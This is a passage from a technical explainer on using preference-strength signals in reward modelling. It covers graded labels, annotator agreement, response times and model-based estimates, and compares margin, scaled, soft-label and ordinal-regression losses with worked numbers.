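Preference strength can also help rank answers that nobody has compared. If people strongly prefer A to C and only weakly prefer A to B, then B should beat C. With reward gaps of 3 and 0.5, B's reward exceeds C's by 2.5, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that B will win 92% of the time. Without the strengths, B and C could come in either order.

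Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether knowing preference strength helps, using simulations where response times indicated strength. Their method performed as well as the plain loss with 61–83% as much data, and randomly shuffling the response times removed the benefit.

Inferring a preference between A and B from how each compares with C is fragile when those comparisons are nearly unanimous. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an example in which A beats C 99% of the time and B beats C 98% of the time. The score gaps are 4.60 and 3.89, so A should beat B with probability σ(0.71) = 0.67. If the model's probability for A over C is off by about 1% in either direction, this prediction changes greatly. It falls to 0.50 when that probability is 0.9801 and rises to 0.995 when it is 0.9999 (the paper prints 0.96, but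 its formula gives 0.995).

A small error in a preference probability can be a large error in reward, because probabilities of 0.9801 and 0.9999 correspond to reward gaps of 3.9 and 9.2. With one label per pair, the plain loss has little effect on where in this range training stops, since the loss on the pair is only 0.02 at one end and 0.0001 at the other. Measuring the difference in value directly could determine how large the gap should be. Xu and Kankanhalli recommend choosing between accepting this instability and deliberately weakening the dominant preferences.

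They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO on artificial preferences about dogs, cats and birds. One animal beat a second in 99% of examples, and the second's win rate against the third varied from 0 to 100%. The dataset never compared the first with the third. The trained model's preferences sometimes jumped from near 0 to near 1 after small changes in the data, but some jumps came where the theory does not predict high sensitivity.

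### Noise in strength labels

Strength labels can be unreliable. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave each of seven tasks, such as estimating ages and distances, to 100 online workers. Some workers entered numbers and others compared pairs. Comparisons derived from the numbers had more errors or disagreements than direct comparisons on every task, for example 46% against 17% for distances between cities. Entering numbers also took 1.4 to 3.6 times as long as comparing pairs.

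These workers scored items separately, whereas annotators who give a strength label rate the difference between two answers they are already comparing. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers reported that stating a payment added only about 6–10% to the time per pair.

Strength labels can also improve a decision without being exact. In the example with behaviours A and B, B wins as long as its average recorded advantage is more than 2.3 times A's, and random errors largely cancel over many pairs. Systematic compression is more dangerous. If annotators record the 5-unit improvements as 2 and the 1-unit improvements as 1, B's contribution falls to 0.6, which is below A's 0.7, so A wins again.

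## Where can information about strength come from, and how reliable is it?

A single choice gives limited information about preference strength. To learn more, developers can ask annotators to rate how much better one response is, count how many annotators agree, time how long each choice takes, or use another model's estimate.

### Graded labels

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that NVIDIA built by asking annotators how strongly they preferred one answer to another. The annotators, from the data-labelling company Scale AI, read a prompt and two answers, rated each answer separately for helpfulness and other qualities, and then chose one of seven options. Six options graded the preference, from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") through −2 ("better") and −1 ("slightly better") to 1, 2 and 3 for the second answer. The seventh was for pairs in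 which neither answer was valid. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option so that annotators would look closely at small differences rather than avoid choosing.

Under the guidelines, "slightly better" means that the answers are equally correct, follow the instructions equally well, and differ in minor ways or as a matter of taste. "Better" means that one answer is clearly better but the other is still appropriate, and "much better" applies, for example, when one answer is correct and the other is wrong. Of the three senses of strength, these grades come closest to a difference in value, but the rubric doesn't account for how much is at stake. A correct answer can be rated "much better" than a wrong one whether the question is about a film's release date or a drug dose. Annotators who see no other difference must choose the shorter answer, so some "slightly better" labels reflect length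 rather than a real preference.

Three to five people graded each pair. Wang and colleagues averaged the three closest grades and rounded to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even the three closest grades spanned more than two points. They also excluded the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to zero, such as a pair graded −1, −1 and 1. This left 7,118 pairs. Once an annotator has read both answers, giving a grade probably adds little work, so most of the cost comes from paying several people per pair.

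They measured agreement with the quadratic-weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Kappa compares the disagreement between two annotators with the level expected by chance. Disagreement is the average squared difference between their grades for the same pair, so a clash between −3 and 3 counts as 36 and one between −1 and 1 counts as 4. The chance level is the same average after matching their grades at random across the dataset. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

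| Stage of processing | Kappa | Disagreement as a share of chance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | 0.489 | 51% |
| After removing outlying grades and pairs with a wide spread | 0.843 | 16% |
| After also removing pairs that averaged zero | 0.878 | 12% |

Keeping only the grades that agree raises kappa even if the annotators are guessing, so the last figure is weaker evidence of reliability than Wang and colleagues take it to be. If three annotators pick among the six grades at random, their raw kappa is 0. Keeping only the pairs where their grades span at most two points raises it to 0.83, and also removing the near-ties raises it to 0.86. Only 28% of pairs would pass the spread filter with three random graders, but all of them would with five, because at least three of the five grades must favour the same answer and grades on the same side never differ by more than two points. The raw figure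 of 0.489 is therefore the best guide to how well the annotators agreed, and it shows that the grades contain real information along with a lot of noise.

The selection can also make a divided vote look unanimous. If five annotators give grades of 1, 1, 1, −2 and −3, the procedure keeps the three 1s and records a slight preference for the second answer. The average of all five grades is −0.4, which favours the first answer.

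Dropping near-ties probably removes many wrong labels, but it also removes the pairs that should have the smallest reward gaps. Without the conflicting labels on those pairs, the model has less evidence that any preference is weak, so it may learn gaps that are too large for close pairs.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same scale for a larger dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which has 40,476 pairs and used specialist annotators for science, code and languages other than English. They report a kappa of 0.890 and compare it with 0.878 for the earlier dataset, but the new figure includes near-ties, so 0.843 is the fairer comparison. Part of the increase may come from how annotators used the scale. The standard deviation of the grades rose from 1.72 to 1.95, and kappa rises when grades are more spread out, even if the typical disagreement stays the same size.

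Annotators also used the scale differently across the subsets of HelpSteer3-Preference. Grades in the general, science and code subsets cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while those in the multilingual subset cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two companies supplying the annotators may have trained them differently, or that the multilingual prompts, from an older collection called ShareGPT, were easier. Neither explanation is enough by itself, because Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, where the grades cluster around zero, and the code prompts also came from ShareGPT. Whatever the cause, a "better" from one group of annotators may not mean the same as a "better" from another.

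In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, four annotators judged each pair and could declare a tie or prefer one answer slightly or significantly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found a raw kappa of only 0.268 for agreement among these annotators. They also computed strengths for HelpSteer2 by subtracting the two answers' separate helpfulness ratings, and got a raw kappa of 0.389. Direct comparisons of largely the same answers gave a higher kappa, 0.489, which fits Shah and colleagues' finding that people compare more reliably than they score.

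### Agreement among annotators

Votes from several people on the same pair give an estimate of its choice probability p. Nobody has to define a grading scale, and datasets with several annotators per pair already contain the votes.

Distinguishing p = 0.6 from p = 0.9 with an error rate of about 5% each way takes about 20 votes per pair. With a cut-off of 16 votes out of 20, a pair with p = 0.6 passes 5.1% of the time and a pair with p = 0.9 fails 4.3% of the time. For the same money, a developer could collect single votes on 20 different pairs, which may teach a reward model more.

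With four votes per pair, as in MultiPref, 66% of pairs with p = 0.9 are unanimous, but so are 16% of pairs with p = 0.6. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, about 81% of unanimous pairs have p = 0.9. Four votes are therefore a poor measure of preference strength for any one pair, but they can still be useful across a whole dataset. Agreement was the most helpful of the three signals that Kaufmann and colleagues tried on MultiPref.

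A split vote can also hide strong preferences on both sides, which a developer misses by treating the pair as a near-tie. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better, with at least one having more than a slight preference, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. When they examined samples of these pairs by hand, the most common cause of disagreement was how long or detailed the answer should be, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, compared with 14% and 24% for errors in the answers. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other.

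### Response time

People tend to choose quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the options are close. Timing a choice costs almost nothing and asks nothing extra of the annotator. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it is strong enough to settle the matter. The evidence after time t is

E(t) = v·t + B(t)

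where v is the difference in value between the two options and B(t) is random noise (Brownian motion). The person chooses the first option when E reaches a barrier at a, and the second when it reaches −a. The height of the barrier represents the person's caution. Two formulas follow:

P(first option) = σ(2av)

average decision time = (a/v) tanh(av), or a² when v = 0

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with the value difference multiplied by 2a. For a person with a = 1, the two formulas give these values.

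| Difference in value v | Probability of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

As v rises from 2 to 4, the decision time halves, but the choices barely change, and detecting the difference in them would take a great many votes. Response time is therefore most useful for strong preferences, where choices contain the least information.

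If choosing the first option counts as 1 and choosing the second as −1, the average choice in the drift-diffusion model is tanh(av). Dividing this by the average decision time gives v/a, the difference in value divided by the person's caution. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use this ratio to estimate what a person likes. They study a bandit problem in which an algorithm chooses which pairs to show someone and must identify that person's favourite option before time runs out. They fitted the model to each participant in three existing datasets of human choices and response times, then simulated that participant's answers. The algorithm picked the wrong favourite less often when it used both choices and times than when it used choices alone. Because the simulated answers came from the same model that the method assumes,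 the test shows only how much response times help if that model is right.

The method works within one person because a stays roughly fixed, but it can fail badly across people. Someone with a = 1 who is indifferent between two options takes an average time of 1. Someone more cautious, with a = 2, takes the same average time when the difference in value is 2, a preference strong enough to make their choice nearly certain. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compare response times only within groups, such as the choices of one annotator, and use only the order of those times.

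Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adapt the idea to training a reward model on an existing dataset. The ratio above suggests minimising (Y − v·t)², where Y is the choice (1 or −1), v is the model's reward gap and t is an estimate of the average decision time. But any error in t then causes an error in v. Sawarni and colleagues add a correction that uses the observed time T and a rough first estimate of the gap, v₀:

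(Y − v₀(T − t) − v·t)²

If t is too low by some amount, v·t is too low by v times that amount and v₀(T − t) is on average too high by v₀ times that amount, so the two errors nearly cancel when v₀ is close to v. In the ideal case, their variance formulas imply that for a person with a = 1, one timed choice is as informative as about 1.8 untimed ones when v = 1, and about 190 when v = 4.

Response times are a less reliable signal of preference strength in real annotation. Sawarni and colleagues tested their use on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including preferences over images. They note that the time a person needs to take in the options is often treated as constant for images but may depend on the text in language tasks. An annotator may spend two minutes reading two long answers and two seconds deciding between them, and the recorded time includes both. Li and colleagues add that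 crowdworkers' attention varies, which makes their times less reliable. Kaufmann and colleagues found that the response times in MultiPref were not useful as a strength signal, possibly because annotators also had to fill in grades, categories and justifications.

More recent theory still relies on strong assumptions. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers a model that must infer a new type of person's preferences from example comparisons. The paper proves that choices alone are not always enough, and that adding response times solves the problem. However, its version of the drift-diffusion model assumes that everyone has the same barrier, meaning that people are equally cautious.

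### Estimates from other models

An existing reward model can score both answers in a new pair, and the difference between the scores can serve as the strength. This takes little effort, but the scale of the scores is hard to interpret. One of the reward models in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on a benchmark, and Wang and colleagues warn that Bradley-Terry scores are not calibrated. When a calibrated model gives answers an 80% chance of being preferred, people prefer them 80% of the time.

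Zhang and colleagues ran Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a strong reward model of the time, on MultiPref and measured the probability it gave to whichever answer it favoured. The average was 0.84 on pairs where the annotators agreed and 0.76 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. A calibrated model should be near 0.5 on the ties. For NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, the average reward gaps between the two answers were 7.33 and 3.48 on the same two groups. The gaps shrink when people see less difference, so they contain some information about strength, but the Bradley-Terry formula would turn a gap of 3.48 into a 97% preference.

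Zhang and colleagues also trained their own reward models, which gave similar reward gaps to pairs with split votes and pairs the annotators agreed on, even when the training data included every annotator's vote. The models they trained to predict a distribution of rewards for each answer, instead of a single number, were better at telling these two kinds of pairs apart. These models scored 0.16 higher on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

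A language model can also grade answers directly. For the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 rated four answers to each of 64,000 prompts on four qualities, and the difference between two answers' average ratings gives a preference strength for that pair. The grading model's mistakes then become part of the training data. Wang and colleagues point out in the HelpSteer3-Preference paper that GPT-4 gets only 86% of RewardBench pairs right and tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it.

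Results in *HelpSteer2-Preference* suggest that reward models copy the tastes of the judges that label their training data. The paper compares its best reward model, trained on human labels, with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data included pairs judged by GPT-4. On hard benchmark pairs labelled by humans, the two models scored within 2.2 percentage points of each other. On hard pairs labelled by GPT-4, the Skywork model scored 10.8 to 19.2 points higher, probably because it had learned GPT-4's preferences, which count as correct on those pairs.

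The estimate can even come from a very small model. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained models with 125 million and 500 million parameters on 30% of a human-labelled dataset, using the plain loss. The small model then labelled the other 70% of pairs, and a larger model trained on those labels with DPO. Each pair's loss was multiplied by a weight

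C = 2(σ(g) − 0.5)

where g is the small model's score for the answer it prefers minus its score for the other. A gap of 0 gives a weight of 0, a gap of 1 gives 0.46 and a gap of 3 gives 0.91.

Afzali and colleagues measured how often an existing reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the one the same model gave before preference training. Averaged over four datasets or subsets, a 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 68.8% with this method and 66.4% with DPO on all the human labels. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.6% and 65.1%. The results are surprising because the small models agreed with the human labels on only 63–69% of pairs. They come from single runs. Because a reward model did the scoring, part of the gain may also come from the small models' labels agreeing with that reward model more than the human labels do.

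The effect of the weights is harder to isolate. Afzali and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one that uses a small model's labels without weights, but its small models were also less accurate, at 52–57%. A better test kept the same small model and changed the weighting formula. Weights of σ(g), which never fall below 0.5, gave an average of 69.4%, compared with 72.7% for C. Training on only the most confident 30% of pairs also did worse than weighting all of them, at 68.5% against 72.3% over six comparisons. Giving doubtful pairs almost no weight therefore seems to help, as long as pairs of moderate confidence stay in.

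C can be far too high even though it lies between 0 and 1, which is Afzali and colleagues' reason for calling it well calibrated. If the small model were calibrated and right 65% of the time, its average weight would be about 0.3. The model learned only from choices, so its confidence also may not match the strength of a human preference. Where it is confidently wrong, for instance because it has learned to favour long answers, the weighting gives those errors the most influence.

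## How do margins, weights and soft labels put strength into the loss?

A strength label such as "much better" can enter the Bradley-Terry loss in three ways. Developers can subtract a number from the reward gap Δ, multiply the loss by a number, or replace the certain label with a probability. The table applies each method to a pair that the model already ranks correctly, with a gap of 1. Training widens the gap when the slope is negative, and widens it faster when the slope is steeper.

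| Loss | Formula | Slope for "slightly better" | Slope for "much better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −log σ(Δ) | −0.269 | −0.269 |
| Margin (m = 1 or 3) | −log σ(Δ − m) | −0.500 | −0.881 |
| Scaled (m = 1 or 3) | −m log σ(Δ) | −0.269 | −0.807 |
| Soft-label (q = 0.75 or 0.95) | −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ) | −0.019 | −0.219 |

All three methods push harder on the "much better" pair, but they behave very differently at other gaps and lead to different rewards.

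### The margin loss

Meta introduced the margin loss to reward modelling in *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of chat models. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and marked their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons and gave each grade its own margin, so that the reward model would learn to score two answers further apart when they differ more. It tried a large set of margins (3, 2, 1 and 0) and a small one (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0).

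The slope of the margin loss is −(1 − σ(Δ − m)), which is the slope of the plain loss at a gap of Δ − m. A margin of m therefore shifts the whole loss curve right by m. With a margin of 3, a correctly ranked pair with a gap of 1 has the same loss and slope as a pair ranked wrongly by 2 has under the plain loss.

A margin m keeps a pair influential for longer as its reward gap Δ grows. With the plain loss, the slope shrinks to −0.1 at a gap of 2.20, and with a margin of 3 it does so at 5.20. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the margin as ensuring a larger difference in reward where the difference in quality is larger, but the loss doesn't guarantee this. The slope is still −0.5 at Δ = m, so training keeps widening the gap beyond that point. A pair can also stay below its margin if other pairs pull the shared parameters the other way.

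The slope of the loss never exceeds 1 in size, however large the margin, so margins matter most for pairs that the model already ranks correctly. If the model scores the rejected response 3 higher than the preferred one, adding a margin of 3 changes the slope only from −0.953 to −0.998.

### The scaled loss

Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss to use the grades in HelpSteer2-Preference. They multiply the plain loss by m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The slope with respect to the reward gap Δ is −m(1 − σ(Δ)), so at any given gap a "much better" pair has three times the influence of a "slightly better" one, whether or not the model ranks the pairs correctly.

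Wang and colleagues point out that weighting pairs by preference strength resembles sampling the stronger pairs more often. A weight of 3 has the same effect as three copies of the pair in one batch. Only the ratios between weights matter much. Doubling every weight would double the gradient, but AdamW, the optimiser Wang and colleagues used, largely cancels such a common factor.

They compare the losses on eight cases, which combine four reward gaps with two grades. The slopes in the last two columns follow from the formulas.

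| Gap Δ | Grade m | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss | Margin slope | Scaled slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 | −0.50 | −0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | −0.50 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 | −0.88 | −0.81 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 | −0.88 | −0.73 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 | −0.98 | −2.19 |
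| −3 | 1 | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 | −0.98 | −0.95 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 | −1.00 | −2.86 |

Wang and colleagues criticise the margin loss because it gives a value of 2.13 to a "much better" pair that the model ranks correctly with a gap of 1. They worry that such a high loss could move the model away from a correct prediction. The slopes of the losses give little support to this worry. Training on that pair widens its gap in the correct direction, and the scaled loss has almost as steep a slope there. The pair could do harm only by outweighing other pairs, and both losses give it at least as much influence as a "slightly better" pair that the model ranks wrongly by 1.

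Their comparison of serious mistakes is more convincing. When the model scores the worse response in a "much better" pair 3 points higher, the scaled loss is about 50% higher than the margin loss, and its slope is nearly three times as steep. The averages over the eight cases are similar, at 2.36 for the scaled loss and 2.48 for the margin loss. But wrong predictions make up 92% of the scaled total, the same share as with the plain loss, and only 82% of the margin total.

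Wang and colleagues also expect the scaled loss to handle annotation errors better, because annotators make more of them on close pairs, which get the lowest weight. *Llama 2* supports the premise. Meta's annotators agreed more often on distinct pairs, and its helpfulness reward model matched 81% of the "significantly better" labels in its own test set but only 55% of the "negligibly better / unsure" ones. However, the weighting amplifies the error when a strong label is wrong, for instance because the annotator mixed up the two answers. If the model correctly prefers the other answer by 3, the mistaken "much better" label gives the scaled loss a slope of −2.86 with respect to the reward gap, while the margin loss's slope never goes below −1.

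### The soft-label loss

The plain loss treats the chosen answer as certain to win, while the soft-label loss gives it a target probability q of winning. The soft-label loss has the same form as the average loss over many votes on one pair, with q in place of the share of votes. Its slope is therefore σ(Δ) − q, which is zero at a gap of log(q / (1 − q)). Beyond that gap the slope is positive, so training narrows the gap. For example, a "slightly better" pair with q = 0.75 has a slope of +0.203 at a gap of 3. The margin loss and the scaled loss never narrow the gap on a pair with one label.

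*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) credits the use of grades as soft labels to a 2024 report by Gunter and colleagues on Apple's language models. The paper's example targets for four grades are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, which correspond to reward gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. A developer who already has preference probabilities can use them directly as targets.

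Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, compute the target from quality scores instead. If the chosen answer's score is higher than the rejected one's by d, the target is

q = σ(γd)

where γ is a scaling number that the developer chooses. In their illustration, two poems rated 10 and 1 get a target of 0.95, and two rated 10 and 7 get a target of 0.7. With γ = 0 every target is 0.5 and the labels teach nothing, and as γ grows the method approaches the plain loss. For their experiments they took scores from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback and from the net votes that answers received on Reddit.

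Substituting this target into the formula for the best gap gives Δ = γd, so the method fits the reward gap to a multiple of the score gap, much as Whitfill and Slocum's cardinal DPO fits it to a stated payment. Cardinal DPO's squared loss has the same slope on every pair whose gap is too small by 1. The soft-label loss enforces large gaps least, because σ is flatter there. For the same error, its slope is −0.225 if the target is 0.75 and −0.075 if it is 0.95.

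Kim and colleagues tuned γ by accuracy on validation data. Accuracy depends only on whether each gap is positive, so tuning γ this way may not make the gap sizes correct.

Soft labels and margins can also work together. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) set both from a measured preference strength. On the pairs with the strongest preferences, margins alone brought only minor improvements, while soft labels kept the training loss from falling too quickly. Combining the two worked particularly well on these pairs.

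### Which gap does each loss aim at?

The slopes describe one training step. To see where training would settle, suppose that each label for a pair marks the better answer with probability p, that wrong labels have the same grade as right ones, and that the model fits the average of the labels.

The average slope of the scaled loss is m(σ(Δ) − p). The weight m multiplies the whole expression, so the slope is zero at Δ = log(p / (1 − p)), as it is for the plain loss.

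With the margin loss, right labels push the gap Δ up with force p σ(m − Δ), and wrong labels push it down with force (1 − p) σ(m + Δ). These forces balance at a wider gap than they would without the margin. For p = 0.9, a margin of m = 1 raises the best gap from 2.20 to 3.10. For large margins, the best gap is close to m + log((2p − 1)/(1 − p)), so each further unit of margin adds about one unit to the gap.

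If a fraction p of the labels are right, the effective target for the soft-label loss is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), the average of q over the right labels and 1 − q over the wrong ones.

| Loss | Best gap, p = 0.6 | Best gap, p = 0.9 | Best gap, one label or unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.41 | 2.20 | no finite gap |
| Scaled, any weight | 0.41 | 2.20 | no finite gap |
| Margin, m = 1 | 0.73 | 3.10 | no finite gap |
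| Margin, m = 3 | 2.32 | 5.08 | no finite gap |
| Soft-label, q = 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| Soft-label, q = 0.95 | 0.36 | 1.82 | 2.94 |

The scaled loss thus changes how much a pair influences training, while the margin and soft-label losses change the reward gap that minimises the loss. With either of the latter two, σ(Δ) no longer estimates the share of people who prefer the chosen answer. If 90% of people prefer an answer, a margin of 3 produces a gap that corresponds to a 99.4% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula. This may be acceptable if the developer wants the gap to represent a difference in value. But with β = 1, reinforcement learning would then multiply the odds of the preferred answer over the other by about 160 instead of 9.

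Soft labels can also make the reward gap too small by counting the same doubt twice. If 90% of "slightly better" labels are right, the wrong ones already limit the gap to 2.20. Adding a target of 0.75 lowers the gap to 0.85, or a 70% preference. A target based on how often annotators agree is therefore correct only if the labels no longer contain those disagreements, for example because the developer replaced each pair's votes with the majority choice.

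These best gaps apply once training has finished, but developers usually train a reward model on the data only once. If a single pair's gap starts at zero and moves in small steps proportional to the loss's slope, then by the time the plain loss has widened the gap to 1, a weight of 3 has widened it to 1.97 and a margin of 3 to 2.28. In a short run, a weight therefore gives strong pairs larger gaps, like a margin, even though it wouldn't change where those gaps settled on noisy labels.

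### When strong and slight preferences conflict

A weight can also change the final answer if pairs with different grades share a reward gap. In the earlier example, behaviour A wins on 70% of prompts, but B's larger advantage on the other 30% gives it more value overall. Suppose the reward model cannot tell the two groups of prompts apart, and annotators correctly mark A's wins as "slightly better" and B's as "much better".

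| Loss | Best gap, A's reward minus B's | Behaviour with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.85 | A |
| Margin (1 and 3) | 1.31 | A |
| Soft-label (0.75 and 0.95) | 0.16 | A |
| Scaled (1 and 3) | −0.25 | B |

The scaled loss ranks B higher because B's 30% of labels, counted three times, outweigh A's 70%. Soft labels would also rank B higher if "slightly better" had a target of 0.65. Non-negative margins cannot do this. When the two rewards are equal, each label for A contributes a gradient of at least 0.5 and each label for B contributes less than 1, so B needs more than a third of the labels to rank higher. A weight is therefore better suited than a margin to trade-offs across prompts, which are a main reason to want strength labels.

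### Versions for DPO

Each loss also works for DPO, where Δ is β times the change in the log-odds of the two answers. Afzali and colleagues used a scaled loss of this kind, with weights taken from a small model's confidence. Kim and colleagues put DPO's Δ into their soft-label loss, which is then lowest when the log-odds change by γd/β.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, developed the margin version. Their loss is −log σ(Δ − m), with the margin, or offset, set to

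m = α f(s(chosen) − s(rejected))

Here s is a quality score, f is an increasing function, and α controls the size of the offset. With α = 0 the method is ordinary DPO. The scores can come from human ratings or from a program, such as a classifier that measures how positive a film review is. Amini and colleagues relate the method to softmax margin, an older technique that penalises more serious mistakes more heavily, and note that the two are equivalent only when the offset is never negative.

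The right size for an offset depends on β. An offset of 3 is ordinary for a reward model, but with β = 0.1 it corresponds to a change of 30 in the log-odds, which is very large for a language model.

### Several things called a margin

Papers use the word "margin" for quantities with different effects. Wang and colleagues call the strength label a margin even in the scaled loss, where it is a weight. Kim and colleagues use the word for a difference in quality scores, which they convert into a probability. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses "implicit margin" for the gap that a DPO model currently assigns.

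Numbers listed as "margins", such as 1, 3 and 10, may be used as weights, so it helps to check where they enter the formula. At a reward gap of 1, the slope of the loss is −2.69 with a weight of 10 and −1.00 with a margin of 10. If 90% of the labels are right, the gap that minimises the average loss is 2.20 with or without the weight, but the margin raises it to 12.08.

### Numbers set by hand

Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these losses follows from a model of how people assign grades. The developer has to decide whether "much better" should get a margin of 3, a weight of 3 or a target of 0.95, and has to decide again whenever the rating scale changes.

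The scaled loss works like sampling strong pairs more often. This partly justifies it, because weighting leaves the Bradley-Terry model of choices unchanged and needs no theory of grading. But the comparison doesn't explain why strong pairs should count three times instead of twice or ten times. The best justification for a particular ratio is the relative value lost by misranking each kind of pair. If misranking a "much better" pair loses three times as much value as misranking a "slightly better" one, it should have three times the weight. Grades alone don't establish that ratio, because they only put the preferences in order, but stated payments could.

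A soft label is easier to check because it is a probability. A developer could measure how often a second annotator agrees with a "slightly better" verdict and use that share as the target. This works only if stronger grades come with higher agreement. For the earlier pair of texts with and without a typo, a target of 0.75 would understate how often people choose the text without the typo, while 0.99 would overstate how much better that text is. Kim and colleagues' formula has the same weakness, because it assumes that the difference in quality determines the probability of a choice.

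Margins can also change during training. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* uses judgements about which of two preferences is stronger, and sets the stronger pair's margin to the model's current reward gap on the weaker pair. If that gap is 0.4, the stronger pair's loss is −log σ(Δ − 0.4), where Δ is its own reward gap. Each update treats the 0.4 as a constant, because otherwise training could lower the loss by shrinking the weaker pair's gap and eventually reversing its ranking. The developer doesn't have to choose any margins, but does need labels that compare the strength of two preferences.

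Amini and colleagues interpret a fixed margin probabilistically. They add random noise (here Gumbel noise) to each answer's reward, as in the derivation of the Bradley-Terry model from noisy judgements. The probability that the chosen answer's noisy reward exceeds the other's by more than m is then σ(Δ − m). Minimising the margin loss therefore maximises the probability that the annotator perceived a difference larger than m.

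The margin loss is an incomplete model of grading. With Meta's larger margins and a reward gap of 1, the probabilities of a perceived difference above 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.73, 0.50, 0.27 and 0.12. An annotator can give only one grade, but these probabilities add up to 1.62 because the events overlap (a difference above 3 is also above 1). If "slightly better" meant a difference between 1 and 2, its probability would be 0.50 − 0.27 = 0.23, and a very large gap would make that grade unlikely. The margin loss has no such upper limit, so it keeps falling as the gap on a "slightly better" pair grows. Ordinal regression gives each grade a lower and an upper threshold, both learned from the data.

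## Can a model learn what "slightly better" means?

Ordinal regression replaces hand-set margins, weights and targets with a model of how annotators choose grades. Statisticians use it for ordered categories such as star ratings and survey answers. Afsharrad and colleagues adapted it to reward modelling by assuming that an annotator perceives the reward gap with some random error and reports the grade whose range contains the perceived gap. Training fits the thresholds between these ranges along with the reward model.

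### From a reward gap to a grade

Let Δ be the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B, whichever one the annotator preferred. If the error follows the logistic distribution, the perceived difference exceeds a threshold t with probability σ(Δ − t). A grade that covers the range from l to u therefore has the probability

P(grade) = σ(Δ − l) − σ(Δ − u)

Seven grades need six thresholds. Suppose these are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and A's reward is 1 higher than B's.

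| Grade | Range of perceived differences | Probability at Δ = 1 | Slope of the loss at Δ = 1 | Best gap for this grade alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | above 3 | 11.9% | −0.88 | no finite gap |
| A better | 1.5 to 3 | 25.8% | −0.50 | 2.25 |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 0 | 1 |
| About equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 19.5% | +0.44 | 0 |
| B slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 10.7% | +0.74 | −1 |
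| B better | −3 to −1.5 | 5.8% | +0.91 | −2.25 |
| B much better | below −3 | 1.8% | +0.98 | no finite gap |

These probabilities add up to 1, unlike the overlapping ones that fixed margins imply. If the gap grows to 4, the probability of "A much better" rises to 73% and that of "A slightly better" falls to 5%.

The likelihood loss is −log P(grade) for the grade that the annotator recorded. Its slope works out as

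slope = σ(Δ − l) − σ(u − Δ)

The lower threshold pushes the gap up and the upper threshold pushes it down, and the two effects cancel halfway between the thresholds. In the example, the best gap for a "slightly better" label is therefore 1. At a gap of 3, the slope for that label is +0.74, so training narrows the gap much faster than it would with a soft label of 0.75, where the slope is +0.20.

The earlier losses are special cases of this method. "Much better" has no upper threshold, so its loss is −log σ(Δ − 3), which is the margin loss with a learned margin. With only two grades and one threshold at zero, the method gives the plain loss.

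Grades also help with the typo example, where 99% of people prefer the corrected text and the plain loss gives a gap of 4.6. If all annotators call the corrected text "slightly better", the best gap under the thresholds above is 1. But because the model uses the same amount of noise for every pair, it then predicts that 18% of annotators will grade the text with the typo as better, when only about 1% would.

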